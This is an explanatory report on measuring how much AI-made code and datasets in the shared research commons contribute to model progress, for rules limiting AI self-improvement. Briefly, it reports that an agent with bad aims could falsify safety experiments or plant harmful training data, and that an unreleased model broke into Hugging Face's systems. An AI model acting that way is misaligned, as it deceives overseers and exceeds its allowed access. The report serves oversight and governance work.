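# AI-made contributions to shared machine learning research, and how rules on AI self-improvement could count them

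## How shared research feeds AI models, and what an attribution threshold would limit

Companies that develop AI models use free software for much of their training, get part of their data from public collections of text, and build on published papers when designing their models. The *research commons* is the code, datasets, models and papers that anyone may use to develop machine learning systems. An *artifact* is a single item in the commons, such as a library or a released model. AI systems now write a growing part of these artifacts, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress in AI is due to AI. Some proposals for governing the technology depend on knowing that amount.

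### What goes into a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds text to the function, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good, and the model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on tasks whose answers a program can score, such as mathematics problems.

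Building a model takes data, training code, a method (the model's design and the recipe for training it) and computing power. The first three come partly from publicly shared work. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes copies of billions of web pages, and other groups publish filtered versions ready for training. Much of the field uses PyTorch, a free library that began at Meta, for the underlying calculations. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. Computing power is the exception, since nobody gives away enough chips and electricity to train a leading model. The large companies also add a great deal of private work, and they rarely publish enough for an outsider to work out how much of a given model comes from shared work.

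An *AI-made contribution* is an artifact, or a change to one, of which an AI system produced a substantial part. Examples include a coding agent's patch to a training library and a collection of exercises that a model wrote to train other models. The exercises are also *synthetic data*, which is training data that a model generated or rewrote.

### Why anyone would limit AI that improves AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Some of this is already routine. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its AI agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do. The article also includes a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes for a slowdown.

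The basic worry is that if AI research accelerates sharply, new capabilities and risks may appear faster than a developer can find and contain them. OpenAI raises this concern in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its rules for dangerous capabilities. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson (2025) argues that fast progress through software alone would also affect competition. Progress now has to wait for new chips and the money to buy them, and a company can judge roughly how fast a rival is moving by how many chips the rival has. Fast software progress would remove both that delay and that way of judging a rival's pace.

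*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the danger of rapid improvement from the danger of automation itself. People who hand most of their research to AI agents may lose track of how their own systems work, and an agent with bad aims could falsify a safety experiment or plant something harmful in training data. The two dangers usually occur together, but they have to be measured differently, and the difference becomes important once some of the AI work happens in another organization.

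One remedy is a ban. In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A ban on all AI assistance would be clearer, but it would cover code completion and the small classifiers that clean web text, and would take the same tools away from safety researchers. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from the dangerous kind. Developers would also resist a ban. The first goal in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) is to build an automated AI researcher, while finding ways for people to stay in the loop.

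The compromise is an *attribution threshold*, a limit on how much of a model's capability gain may be due to AI assistance in research. Developers may use AI in research, but someone measures how much faster or further it takes them, and above a set figure they must stop or add safeguards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue instead for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That kind of cap would apply to a system however it was developed, while an attribution threshold applies only to the part of the gain that AI produced, so someone has to identify that part.

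### Four things to specify

The first is the gain, which needs a unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers one through a statistical method that puts many tests and models on a single numerical scale, so that even models that never took the same test can be compared. Another unit is efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same ability as before.

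In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set a threshold for AI research at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities grow or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified the wording in version 3.1. The two measures can differ widely. For example, if half of each year's gain comes from bigger computers and half from research, doubling the output of research raises the overall pace by only 50 percent.

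The share of a developer's gain due to AI is (G − G₀) / G, where G is the gain over some period and G₀ is the gain the developer would have made in that period without AI assistance. If AI makes progress k times as fast and nothing else changes, then G = kG₀ and the share is 1 − 1/k. A twofold speed-up gives a share of one half, a threefold speed-up two thirds, and a fivefold speed-up four fifths. This allows a rough comparison of thresholds stated in different terms. But nobody observes G₀, so most proposals substitute the pace of some earlier period. That substitute fails whenever something else has changed since, such as staff numbers, chip supply or the quality of public data.

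The limit is a number that triggers a consequence, which may be anything from a report to a halt. The last element is the boundary, which determines whether the rule counts only the AI that the developer's own staff used or also the AI that other people used to produce the shared research the developer drew on. Existing texts are mostly about the limit and contain very little about the boundary.

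### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

The most explicit company rule of this kind is in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires stronger security controls at that level.

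OpenAI calls a model "Critical" if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator, which should appear early, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is met once the model has, for several months, caused generational improvements, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

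The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold takes effect too late, because roughly three years of progress can accumulate first. That estimate is reasonable, since six months at five times the 2024 pace equals thirty months of progress, before counting any acceleration on the way to that pace. The post also objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has crossed the line. In OpenAI's published safety report on its model GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator.

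The third objection, which matters most for attribution, is that nobody can measure the terms. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to establish that two improvements are equivalent, or specify how long "several months" is. A company chooses its own version names, so it can make a generation as large or as small as it likes. Even the best-studied trend is known only imprecisely. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how long it takes for better algorithms to halve the computing power needed for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

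That is a factor of about three. The post compares OpenAI's fivefold figure unfavourably with a twofold one that Anthropic used, but a twofold change is harder to detect when the uncertainty is that wide, so the stricter threshold would need better measurement. The post's remedy avoids this problem by dropping attribution. OpenAI would halt when its models reach a "time horizon" of two months on the tests of METR, an evaluation organization, as judged by an independent body. A time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Because this measures what a model can do, nobody needs to know who or what produced the improvement.

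Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 update could allow OpenAI to release even a model with critical risk if a rival laboratory had already released a similar one.

OpenAI has since had to act on a Critical threshold, though in cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. The framework prescribes the same halt for both. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its model Astra might meet the cybersecurity threshold. Shortly before, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and continued smaller-scale training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework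 and described stronger safeguards for release. In practice, "halt" has meant pausing only some training. OpenAI has also said that it will revise the framework, so the self-improvement threshold may change.

### Davidson's test, and that of Clymer and colleagues

Davidson's note comes closer to a true attribution threshold. Davidson sets the danger point at AI that could triple a laboratory's pace of software progress relative to 2020–23. Software here includes training algorithms, prompting and the tools around a model. So that companies stop before that point, Davidson proposes a pause at a doubling unless strong protective measures are already in place, including sign-off by an outside party and security that can withstand attacks by a state.

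The doubling has two conditions. The laboratory must have made three years' worth of progress in eighteen months or less, and the acceleration must be "plausibly due to AI". For a laboratory that used to halve its training requirements every year, the first condition means an eightfold reduction in eighteen months. The second relies on staff judgment, surveys and randomized trials. If AI is very likely responsible, a shorter record of one year's progress in six months is enough. If the cause is in doubt, the laboratory should pause while it finds out. A separate test of whether AI can do research tasks on its own is meant to catch a jump too sudden for these conditions to detect. Davidson calls the proposal a rough note, shared for feedback.

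Clymer and colleagues, writing after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, also use a comparison with a world without AI. A laboratory crosses their first threshold when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This threshold measures dependence on AI, so a laboratory could cross it while progressing at an ordinary pace. The second threshold concerns speed. Agents cross it if they can quickly improve to catastrophic capabilities (within a year, for example), using less than 100 times the training compute of the leading developers and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

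The tests from Davidson and from Clymer and colleagues are only proposals, as is the time-horizon limit from LessWrong. OpenAI's fivefold threshold is company policy, as is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Anthropic's commitments have changed, though. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version promised a pause if safeguards fell behind, and Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. The framework's tiers for loss of control describe what a model can do and set no figure for a speed-up.

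### Internal and inherited gain

*Internal gain* is improvement from AI assistance inside the organization that trains the model. *Inherited gain* is improvement a developer gets from artifacts that other organizations made with AI.

Suppose a laboratory called Alder bans its staff from using AI tools. Its model scored 50 on some agreed scale last year and 62 this year. Alder's researchers trace 4 of the 12 points to a training method they worked out by hand and the other 8 to a free dataset that another company's model wrote. Suppose also that a rule allows no more than half of a model's gain to be due to AI. If the rule counts only internal gain, Alder's AI share is zero. If it also counts inherited gain, the same model's AI share could be as high as two thirds (8/12), which would put Alder over the limit. The share would be lower if people might have compiled a dataset worth some of those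 8 points.

OpenAI's text gives no clear answer for Alder. The High level concerns assistance to OpenAI's own researchers, so it covers internal gain. The Critical level depends on how soon the next generation of models arrives, which reflects all contributions, since a better public dataset speeds progress whoever wrote it. But the level also requires that OpenAI's model cause the improvement, and the framework has no method for excluding other contributions. Davidson's randomized trials would exclude inherited ones, though not by design. These trials compare staff who have access to a model with staff who do not, and both groups use the same public libraries and datasets. Anything the laboratory has inherited therefore raises both groups' results and cancels out in the comparison.

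The right boundary depends on which danger the limit is meant to address. If the concern is speed, the limit should count inherited gain, because governments and safety teams get no extra time to adapt when the AI work was done elsewhere. If the concern is that people will lose control of research inside a company, internal gain is the better measure, although a public dataset could still bring a hidden flaw into a laboratory that never ran an AI agent.

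There are serious practical objections to counting inherited gain. Alder can switch off its own tools, but it cannot undo a dataset that already exists. If every developer draws on the same shared research, a broad limit could cause all of them to exceed it at once. A narrow limit that excludes inherited gain is easier to obey but also easier to evade. A company close to its limit could leave the AI-assisted work to a partner, wait for the partner to publish it, and download the result.

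## AI-written code in the software that developers share

Code has better records than any other part of the research commons. Developers keep most free software in *repositories*, which are folders with a history of every change, and the website GitHub hosts most of the public ones. Each saved change is a *commit*, with an author, a date and a short message. An outsider who wants to change a project sends a *pull request*, a bundle of commits with a description. A maintainer reviews the request and merges it into the main copy or rejects it. These records could let anyone trace AI-written code to the tool that produced it and the organization that runs the tool, but the record of AI authorship often disappears when a maintainer merges the request.

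### One speed-up, from chatbot to server

On 27 January 2025, a contributor with the account name ngxson proposed a change to make llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers, faster inside web browsers. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying long lists of numbers and adding up the results, and modern processors have instructions that handle several numbers at once. For many of the compressed formats in which llama.cpp stores a model's weights, the browser version still processed the numbers one at a time. According to ngxson (2025), in *ggml : x2 speed for WASM by optimizing SIMD*, DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote 99 percent of the new code.

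The remaining work took more than one percent of the effort. *convert ARM NEON to WASM SIMD prompt* (ngxson, 2025), which contains the published prompts and notes, describes how ngxson pasted existing functions into DeepSeek's free chat site, along with a finished example, and asked for a browser version. R1 took three to five minutes per reply. It got the simple formats right on the first attempt, but the complicated ones mostly took four to eight more prompts. The hardest format did not work until ngxson told R1 to optimize one part and leave the rest alone. ngxson also wrote the tests to check whether the code worked.

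In ngxson's benchmarks on a small Llama model, text generation sped up from 27 to 70 tokens per second in one format and from 29 to 57 in another, with almost no change in the quality of the model's predictions. But a reviewer found a buffer overflow, a type of security bug. R1's code cleared twice as many bytes as the array held, which would overwrite whatever came next in memory. The same reviewer supplied a simpler routine that replaced part of R1's, so the 99 percent figure describes the first version better than the final one. The maintainer who approved the change wrote that they had not run any tests themselves. ngxson merged it on 12 February.

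At the writing stage, the repository's history contained no trace of R1, because ngxson had copied the code out of a chat window and committed it from a personal account. R1's role is recorded only because ngxson described it in the pull request. The merge then combined eight commits into one. The merged commit keeps the title *ggml : x2 speed for WASM by optimizing SIMD* and lists the human reviewer as a co-author, but its message does not mention DeepSeek or AI, so a program that searches commit messages for the names of AI tools would miss it. The title does include the number 11453, which a reader can use to find the pull request and ngxson's description.

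By 26 February two other developers had copied the commit into their own versions of llama.cpp. In April 2026 another developer sped up a part that R1 had left slow, and cited the earlier work only by number. A *hop* is a step from one artifact to another built with it. The April change is one hop from R1's code, and its message doesn't indicate that an AI system wrote the code it extends.

Most users install a release, a numbered version that is often already compiled, and they usually get the program's files without the history of commits. To learn whether a server runs R1's code, an engineer would have to work out which commits went into the installed version, follow the numbers to the pull requests and read the descriptions. Nobody has much reason to do this. The project can't trace who uses the code either, because people who download free software don't have to tell anyone. One use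 that ngxson documented was a browser demonstration on Hugging Face, which ran the new code before the merge.

### Disclosure markers and how to find them

A *disclosure marker* is a note in a project's records that an AI tool took part in a change. The llama.cpp commit has none, partly because R1 ran in a chat window with no access to the repository. A coding agent, by contrast, is a language model running in a loop, with tools to read and edit files, run tests and often commit the result. Many agents add a marker when they commit, usually a line at the end of the commit message with "Co-authored-by" and the tool's name. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prescribes an "Assisted-by" line with both the tool and the model version. The version helps with attribution because it connects a change to a model of known ability.

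Agents differ in the traces they leave, so a count depends heavily on where the researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for four kinds:

- an account that belongs to the agent, such as the one OpenHands uses;
- a phrase in the commit message, such as "Generated by Replit" or a co-author line for Claude;
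- a suffix on a human author's name, which is how the tool Aider marks its work (355 developers, 25,215 commits);
- a settings or instruction file for an agent in the repository, which shows that someone prepared the project for the agent but doesn't identify any change that the agent made.

The number of commits attributed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depends heavily on the search method. A search for its account in the archive's October 2025 edition found 28,154 commits. Adding the search for phrases in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, so the account search alone missed almost 97 percent of them.

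Khosravani and Mockus call the larger figure a lower bound. That is a little too confident, because they checked a sample of phrase matches by hand and found that a quarter of those from that edition, across all agents, were wrong. Name searches can also return false matches, because some human programmers are called Claude. But even if a quarter of Claude Code's phrase matches were false, the two searches together would still find more than twenty times as many commits as the account search.

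Khosravani and Mockus found traces of OpenAI's agent Codex in only 843 commits, but it appears in 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset they used for comparison. Claude Code has the opposite pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests in that dataset. They attribute the Codex gap to *squash merges*, in which GitHub combines the commits of a pull request into one, which can remove the agent's credit. The human reviewer's credit survived a squash merge at llama.cpp, so projects could keep the agent's credit too if they wanted to.

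Some AI use leaves no marker. Assistants that complete lines as a programmer types don't sign the code, and developers can switch off an agent's signature in its settings, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Much?*. Their second study, *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), found signs that unmarked AI use is common. The median commit without a marker added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in projects started after August 2025. The researchers find it implausible that people suddenly began writing so much more per commit, and suspect that agents wrote many of the unmarked commits in the newer projects. New projects also tend to grow in large steps, which may explain some of the difference.

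### How much shared code has a marker

Published figures run from under 1 percent to over 70 percent, mainly because they count different things in different places.

The lowest estimate comes from *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* by the analyst firm RedMonk. It covers about 24,000 commits to 15 widely used projects in the first half of 2026. Only a few dozen, less than 1 percent, had an AI tool as author or co-author. RedMonk presents this as a minimum and says the sample favours projects in C, an old language common in basic infrastructure.

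The figure is higher in a much larger set of 5,682 GitHub repositories, which hold the code for the packages that other software depends on most, across 16 package collections. The share of their commits with an explicit marker rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. For packages in Python, the main language of machine learning, the average over the year was 2.57 percent.

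The difference from RedMonk's result comes mostly from the choice of projects. Searching RedMonk's 15 projects for the same two kinds of marker, leaving out merge commits, gives 0.54 percent, while the same search of the larger set gives 3.57 percent. Including two more kinds of marker raises these figures to 1.05 and 4.13 percent. Using the larger set therefore adds about three percentage points, and the extra markers add about half a point. The larger set includes many newer and company-run projects. Ten of its repositories account for about 41 percent of its marked commits, and most of its active repositories have none.

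The growth is also hard to interpret. A jump in February and March 2026 came mainly from Claude Code's co-author lines, while co-author lines for Cursor and Copilot remained rare. Anthropic released two new models in February, so the jump may reflect greater use of Claude Code. But when one product produces most of the markers, a change in its default settings could move the whole series even if the share of code written by AI stayed the same.

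Khosravani and Mockus found a similar rise in their archive, from 1.6 percent of commits in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026. These percentages cover only projects that had at least one commit with an AI trace in that period.

Counting projects instead of commits gives far higher numbers, since a single AI trace is enough for a project to count. In their first study, Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. By early April, the estimate for nearly the same projects was 26 to 33 percent. For 12,794 projects created after August 2025, they estimated 72 to 76 percent. Among the newer projects with detected AI use or activity that the researchers could analyse, 41 percent had AI traces in more than a fifth of their commits. The sample included only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of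 code, which the researchers acknowledge may favour projects in which agents produce a lot of code quickly.

The most recent figures come from the market-analysis site Amplifying. Its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that 21 percent of 1,805 public pull requests sampled up to the end of October had an agent's mark, nearly all from Claude Code. A month of searches across 32 programming languages gave 30 percent. The page mixes live numbers with older commentary, and it describes a rise from 18,800 to 1.6 million weekly pull requests as about twentyfold when it is eighty-five-fold. The figures are still good evidence that agents now produce a sizeable part of public code. They are poor evidence about the libraries that AI developers install, because the samples include personal projects that nobody else uses.

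AI software attracts a large part of this activity. Amplifying classified the projects in its sample by subject and placed 36 percent of the agents' work in AI and machine learning. Robbes and colleagues found that agent-related topics dominate among the newer projects that use agents. For both Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, and Hugging Face, they also found traces of agents in the files of about a quarter of the older repositories. The share was about half for the newer repositories, but these included only 16 from Nvidia and 6 from Hugging Face.

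### vLLM and SGLang

Broad samples can't show what happened in the few programs on which AI developers depend most. Two of these, vLLM and SGLang, are free programs that run a finished language model and answer many users' requests at once. In *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026) collected all 33,228 pull requests that the two projects merged up to June 2026. The number merged each month had grown about twentyfold, and they conclude that this growth was "overwhelmingly human-driven".

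If that were right, developers would inherit very little AI-made improvement from two central pieces of shared software, which would be important for an attribution threshold. The evidence is the type of account that submitted each pull request. GitHub labels accounts as either users or bots, and bots submitted only 31 of 18,213 merged requests at vLLM and 1 of 14,830 at SGLang. Li and colleagues conclude that automated pull requests can't explain the growth.

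Account types support that narrow conclusion, but they don't show who wrote the code. If a person has Claude Code write an entire change and then submits it, the account still appears as a human user, as ngxson's did with R1's code. vLLM's contribution guide bans "pure agent" pull requests and makes a human submitter responsible for reviewing every changed line. Contributors who use AI for anything substantial must mention it in the description and add a marker to the commit. Under those rules, the share of bot accounts would be close to zero whether AI wrote none of the code or all of it.

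The study contains a more cautious passage that conflicts with its headline. Li and colleagues suggest there that AI-generated pull requests may make up a large part of the total, and they concede that they did not measure AI authorship. Their reason for suspecting AI is that individual developers could not produce such growth unless the teams had grown by a similar factor. But the teams did grow by a similar factor, as their own monthly averages show:

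| | vLLM, February–September 2023 | vLLM, January 2025–June 2026 | SGLang, January–May 2024 | SGLang, January 2025–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per month | 38 | 797 | 42 | 743 |
| Authors per month | 12 | 274 | 14 | 186 |
| Merged pull requests per author | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

At vLLM, the number of authors grew slightly faster than the number of merged pull requests. At SGLang, output per author rose by about a third. The size of a typical contribution hardly changed in either project. The simplest explanation for most of the growth is therefore that many more people contributed, as one would expect of successful software in a booming field. These figures don't show how much of each contribution AI wrote, or whether some newcomers could contribute only because an agent helped them through unfamiliar code.

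Counting disclosures of AI use would help considerably in establishing how much of the code AI wrote. vLLM asks contributors to disclose AI use in both pull request descriptions and commits. Its pull requests are public, so a researcher could search them in an afternoon or so, including the commits from before each merge. The count would be a minimum, since some contributors may not disclose their AI use. To estimate how much goes undisclosed, the researcher could take a random sample of pull requests and ask the contributors how they wrote their changes, or compare the changes with agent session logs where contributors are willing to share them.

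None of this would show that AI caused the growth. That would require knowing how many changes the same people would have contributed without AI. An experiment could give some contributors an agent and have others do similar tasks without one. Li and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, comparing teams that adopted AI tools at different times.

### From more code to better models

More code helps a model developer only if it is released and improves something the developer uses. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. If activity rose by the full 180 percent, each release would involve roughly twice as much of it as before. Perhaps releases have become larger, but the downloads suggest that much of the extra work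 added little that users wanted. Downloads are a weaker measure of value for established libraries, because a faster version of PyTorch could help every laboratory that already has it without attracting new users.

The extra code can get stuck in review. The number of pull requests merged for every one opened fell from 0.69 to 0.54 at vLLM and from 0.70 to 0.62 at SGLang. Whatever the cause, submissions have outgrown the maintainers' capacity to merge them. If AI makes it easy to submit low-value changes, it may even slow a project down by taking up reviewers' time. Under vLLM's guide, contributors should not send isolated fixes such as a single corrected typo, and most outsiders can have no more than six pull requests open at a time.

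Accepted code varies enormously in value, but a count of commits gives each one the same weight. The value is easiest to calculate when a change makes code faster. If a routine takes up a fraction f of a job's running time and a change makes the routine s times as fast, the whole job takes (1 − f) + f/s of its former time. Doubling the speed of a routine that takes up 40 percent of a training run's time therefore cuts the total by 20 percent, while doubling the speed of one that takes up 2 percent cuts it by only 1 percent.

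No fixed multiplier can convert AI's share of commits into its share of the performance gain. Suppose that a training library merges 1,000 commits in a year and that AI wrote 50 of them, or 5 percent. If one of the 50 is the large speed-up and nothing else affects performance, AI produced all of the gain. If a person wrote the speed-up and AI's 50 commits were corrections to the manual, AI produced none of it.

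The value of a commit also depends on who uses it. R1's change more than doubled the speed of some models in a browser, but a laboratory that trains models on thousands of specialized chips never runs that code, so its f is zero. A much smaller change to a library for training on those chips could be worth far more to that laboratory. Other useful changes don't affect speed. Khosravani and Mockus found words associated with bug fixes in 55 percent of Claude Code's commits, compared with 42 percent of human commits in the same projects. A bug fix may save a laboratory weeks if it prevents a training run from crashing, but it saves no time if it only corrects an error message.

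Even a precise measurement of a change's effect would not show what would have happened without AI, which is G₀ in the formula for AI's share. ngxson wrote that using R1 had saved another weekend of work. If so, the browser version would probably have become faster anyway, perhaps a week later, and AI's contribution was that week. An experienced llama.cpp developer argued in the same discussion that a human engineer who went through the full optimization process would have produced better code than R1. But ngxson had only one free Sunday for the idea and might have dropped it without R1. Small savings like this can also add up to substantial acceleration when they occur in thousands of projects at once, especially where one change has to wait for another.

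A developer can measure the effect of a single change by running the same job with and without it, as ngxson did. Doing this for a year of AI-written changes to a large library would be much harder. Later commits build on earlier ones, so removing the commits marked as AI-written would often break the program, and unmarked AI-written code would remain in both versions of the test.

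## Public datasets that models wrote, rewrote or filtered

A change to shared software at least leaves a record of who submitted it. A dataset usually reaches its users as finished files with a description page, called a card, which may be the only evidence of where the text came from. Models help make datasets in at least six ways, some of which leave no trace in the files.

### How one model shapes another's training data

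In the simplest case, a model writes the examples. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes part of Cosmopedia, a public collection of textbook-style passages. That part has more than ten million records that a model generated from excerpts of web pages. Each record includes the prompt, so the model's role is clear. If a publisher leaves out the prompt and the model's name, the writing style is the only evidence left that a model wrote the text.

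A model can also write answers to existing questions, which people may have written. In mathematics these answers are often reasoning traces, which work through a problem step by step. Training a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher" is called distillation, and the gain can be large. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher solve 5,000 mathematics problems and kept the 2,400 traces that passed their checks. After training on them, a small student's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 64.5 to 75.5 percent. The experiment did not compare the traces with solutions written by people, so it shows how much the data helped but not how much of that was due to AI.

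Other roles are harder to see. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, found that Nvidia had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rephrase and translate pages from Common Crawl. The resulting text presents facts from the original pages in Qwen's wording. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, used a model called olmOCR to extract the text of scientific papers from PDFs for its Olmo 3 models. The wording is still that of the papers' authors, so the only visible traces of olmOCR are its reading errors.

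Filtering leaves even less evidence of a model's involvement. A model scores each page for quality, and the publisher keeps the high-scoring pages unchanged. The model's scores determine which pages are removed, and users of the finished dataset never see those pages.

A model that judges answers during training may leave no dataset behind. For some Olmo 3 models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B graded Olmo's answers to prompts that had no checkable solution, and training shifted Olmo's weights towards the kind of answer that earned high grades. Qwen's grades shaped the result, but none of its writing entered the training text.

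Any of these roles can produce inherited gain when the model belongs to another organization. A search for machine-written text would miss models that only filtered or judged the data.

### Following the chain through published documents

Adhikesaven and colleagues built a system called ModSleuth to reconstruct these links from what developers publish. They distinguish *direct dependencies*, the upstream models and datasets that affect a model's training or weights, from *indirect dependencies*, which influence the developers' decisions without entering training. A model that generated, transcribed or filtered training data is a direct dependency, and so is the data used to build such a filter. Indirect dependencies include a benchmark that helped developers choose between two recipes, or a method they explicitly adopted from earlier work. General citations and comparisons with rival models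 don't count as either.

ModSleuth, which runs on Claude Code, first collects a release's official documents, including technical reports, cards, code and announcements. It then lists every model and dataset they mention and works out which names refer to the same thing. This is difficult because a paper may use the name "Olmo 3 32B" while the code points to one of several saved versions. ModSleuth therefore arranges names from vague to exact and attaches each link at the most specific level that the evidence supports. On a second reading, it records the links, each with a source excerpt, and flags contradictions for review. It then repeats the process for each upstream artifact.

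A release rarely documents how the tools behind its data were made. For example, the card for SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, lists FineMath, a dataset of mathematical web pages, as a source. FineMath's card describes a classifier, a small model whose scores determined which pages to include. According to the classifier's own card, its developers trained it on ratings that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, gave sample pages for educational value. Llama's ratings therefore indirectly influenced which pages SmolLM3 trained on.

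That makes three hops from Llama to SmolLM3, or four if the ratings count as a separate artifact. SmolLM3's card does not list Llama as a source, and the selected pages might not contain any text Llama wrote. Even when the whole chain is known, Llama's contribution is uncertain, because people could have rated the sample pages instead, though that would have cost more.

### What ModSleuth found

The researchers first tried to draw complete graphs by hand, but many hours of work on a single model did not produce a reasonably exhaustive one. Without a complete graph to compare against, they counted verified links. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the evidence cited for each link, searched the web for confirmation and marked the link as verified, refuted or unclear. Across four well-documented releases, ModSleuth found 1,060 verified links. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose systems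 given the same task, found 314.

ModSleuth's advantage came mainly from the two largest releases. For DR Tulu, an Ai2 model for research tasks, GPT-5.5 Pro found 46 links and ModSleuth found 44. The measure is also limited because it scores systems higher for finding more links but gives no error rate. Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge that both the extraction and the checking rely on Claude, which could make the same mistake in both steps.

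| Release | Verified links from its own investigation | Verified links in the merged graph | Upstream artifacts | Longest chain, in hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Instruct version for the last two columns) | 305 | 481 | 409 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 613 | 1,023 | 465 | 5 |
| DR Tulu | 44 | 62 | 17 | 2 |
| SmolLM3 (base version for the last two columns) | 98 | 127 | 78 | 3 |

The merged graph includes links that ModSleuth found while investigating a different release. It contains 1,654 separate links upstream of the four releases, and 72 percent of them are direct. Several releases share some of the links. In these releases, models influence each other mostly through data. 350 links concern operations on data, such as generating, rewriting or filtering it, and only 28 concern weights, as when one model starts from a copy of another.

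Between 75 and 82 percent of each release's links lead to an artifact from another organization. A boundary that excluded inherited gain would therefore leave out most of the recorded links, but not necessarily most of the gain, because links, like commits, vary enormously in value. For example, an outside mathematics dataset supplied 1.36 percent of the data in one of Nvidia's training mixes. Also, not every link involves AI work. Of Olmo 3's 272 direct links, 89 lead to a model, and the rest lead to datasets that people, models or both may have written.

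Adhikesaven and colleagues believe that at most a few experts knew about their examples, and conversations with the developers suggested that even the developers had not known about some of them. DR Tulu's main paper attributes its generated training data to OpenAI's models. An appendix mentions additional examples from ScholarQA, another Ai2 system, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. This default is good evidence, but not proof, that Claude wrote those examples. In another case, a Qwen model had transformed code data several steps upstream of some Olmo 3 models whose model cards did not mention it.

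An auditor who reads only cards will miss most of this. In the full graph, which also covers artifacts outside the four releases' ancestry, 23.5 percent of links were supported only by training code and another 30.5 percent only by technical reports. One Olmo 3 training script, for example, lists datasets whose file names identify the OpenAI models that wrote the answers.

The graph also shows that Qwen models directly shaped the training of 167 other artifacts, and Llama models that of 157. Developers can change which models they build on. Llama 3's licence prohibits using its output to improve other language models, and for three parts of Olmo 3's training data, Ai2 rebuilt existing recipes with Qwen models that have more permissive terms. That may settle a licensing question, but a model's work counts the same toward an attribution threshold whichever company made the model.

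### Datasets built from other datasets

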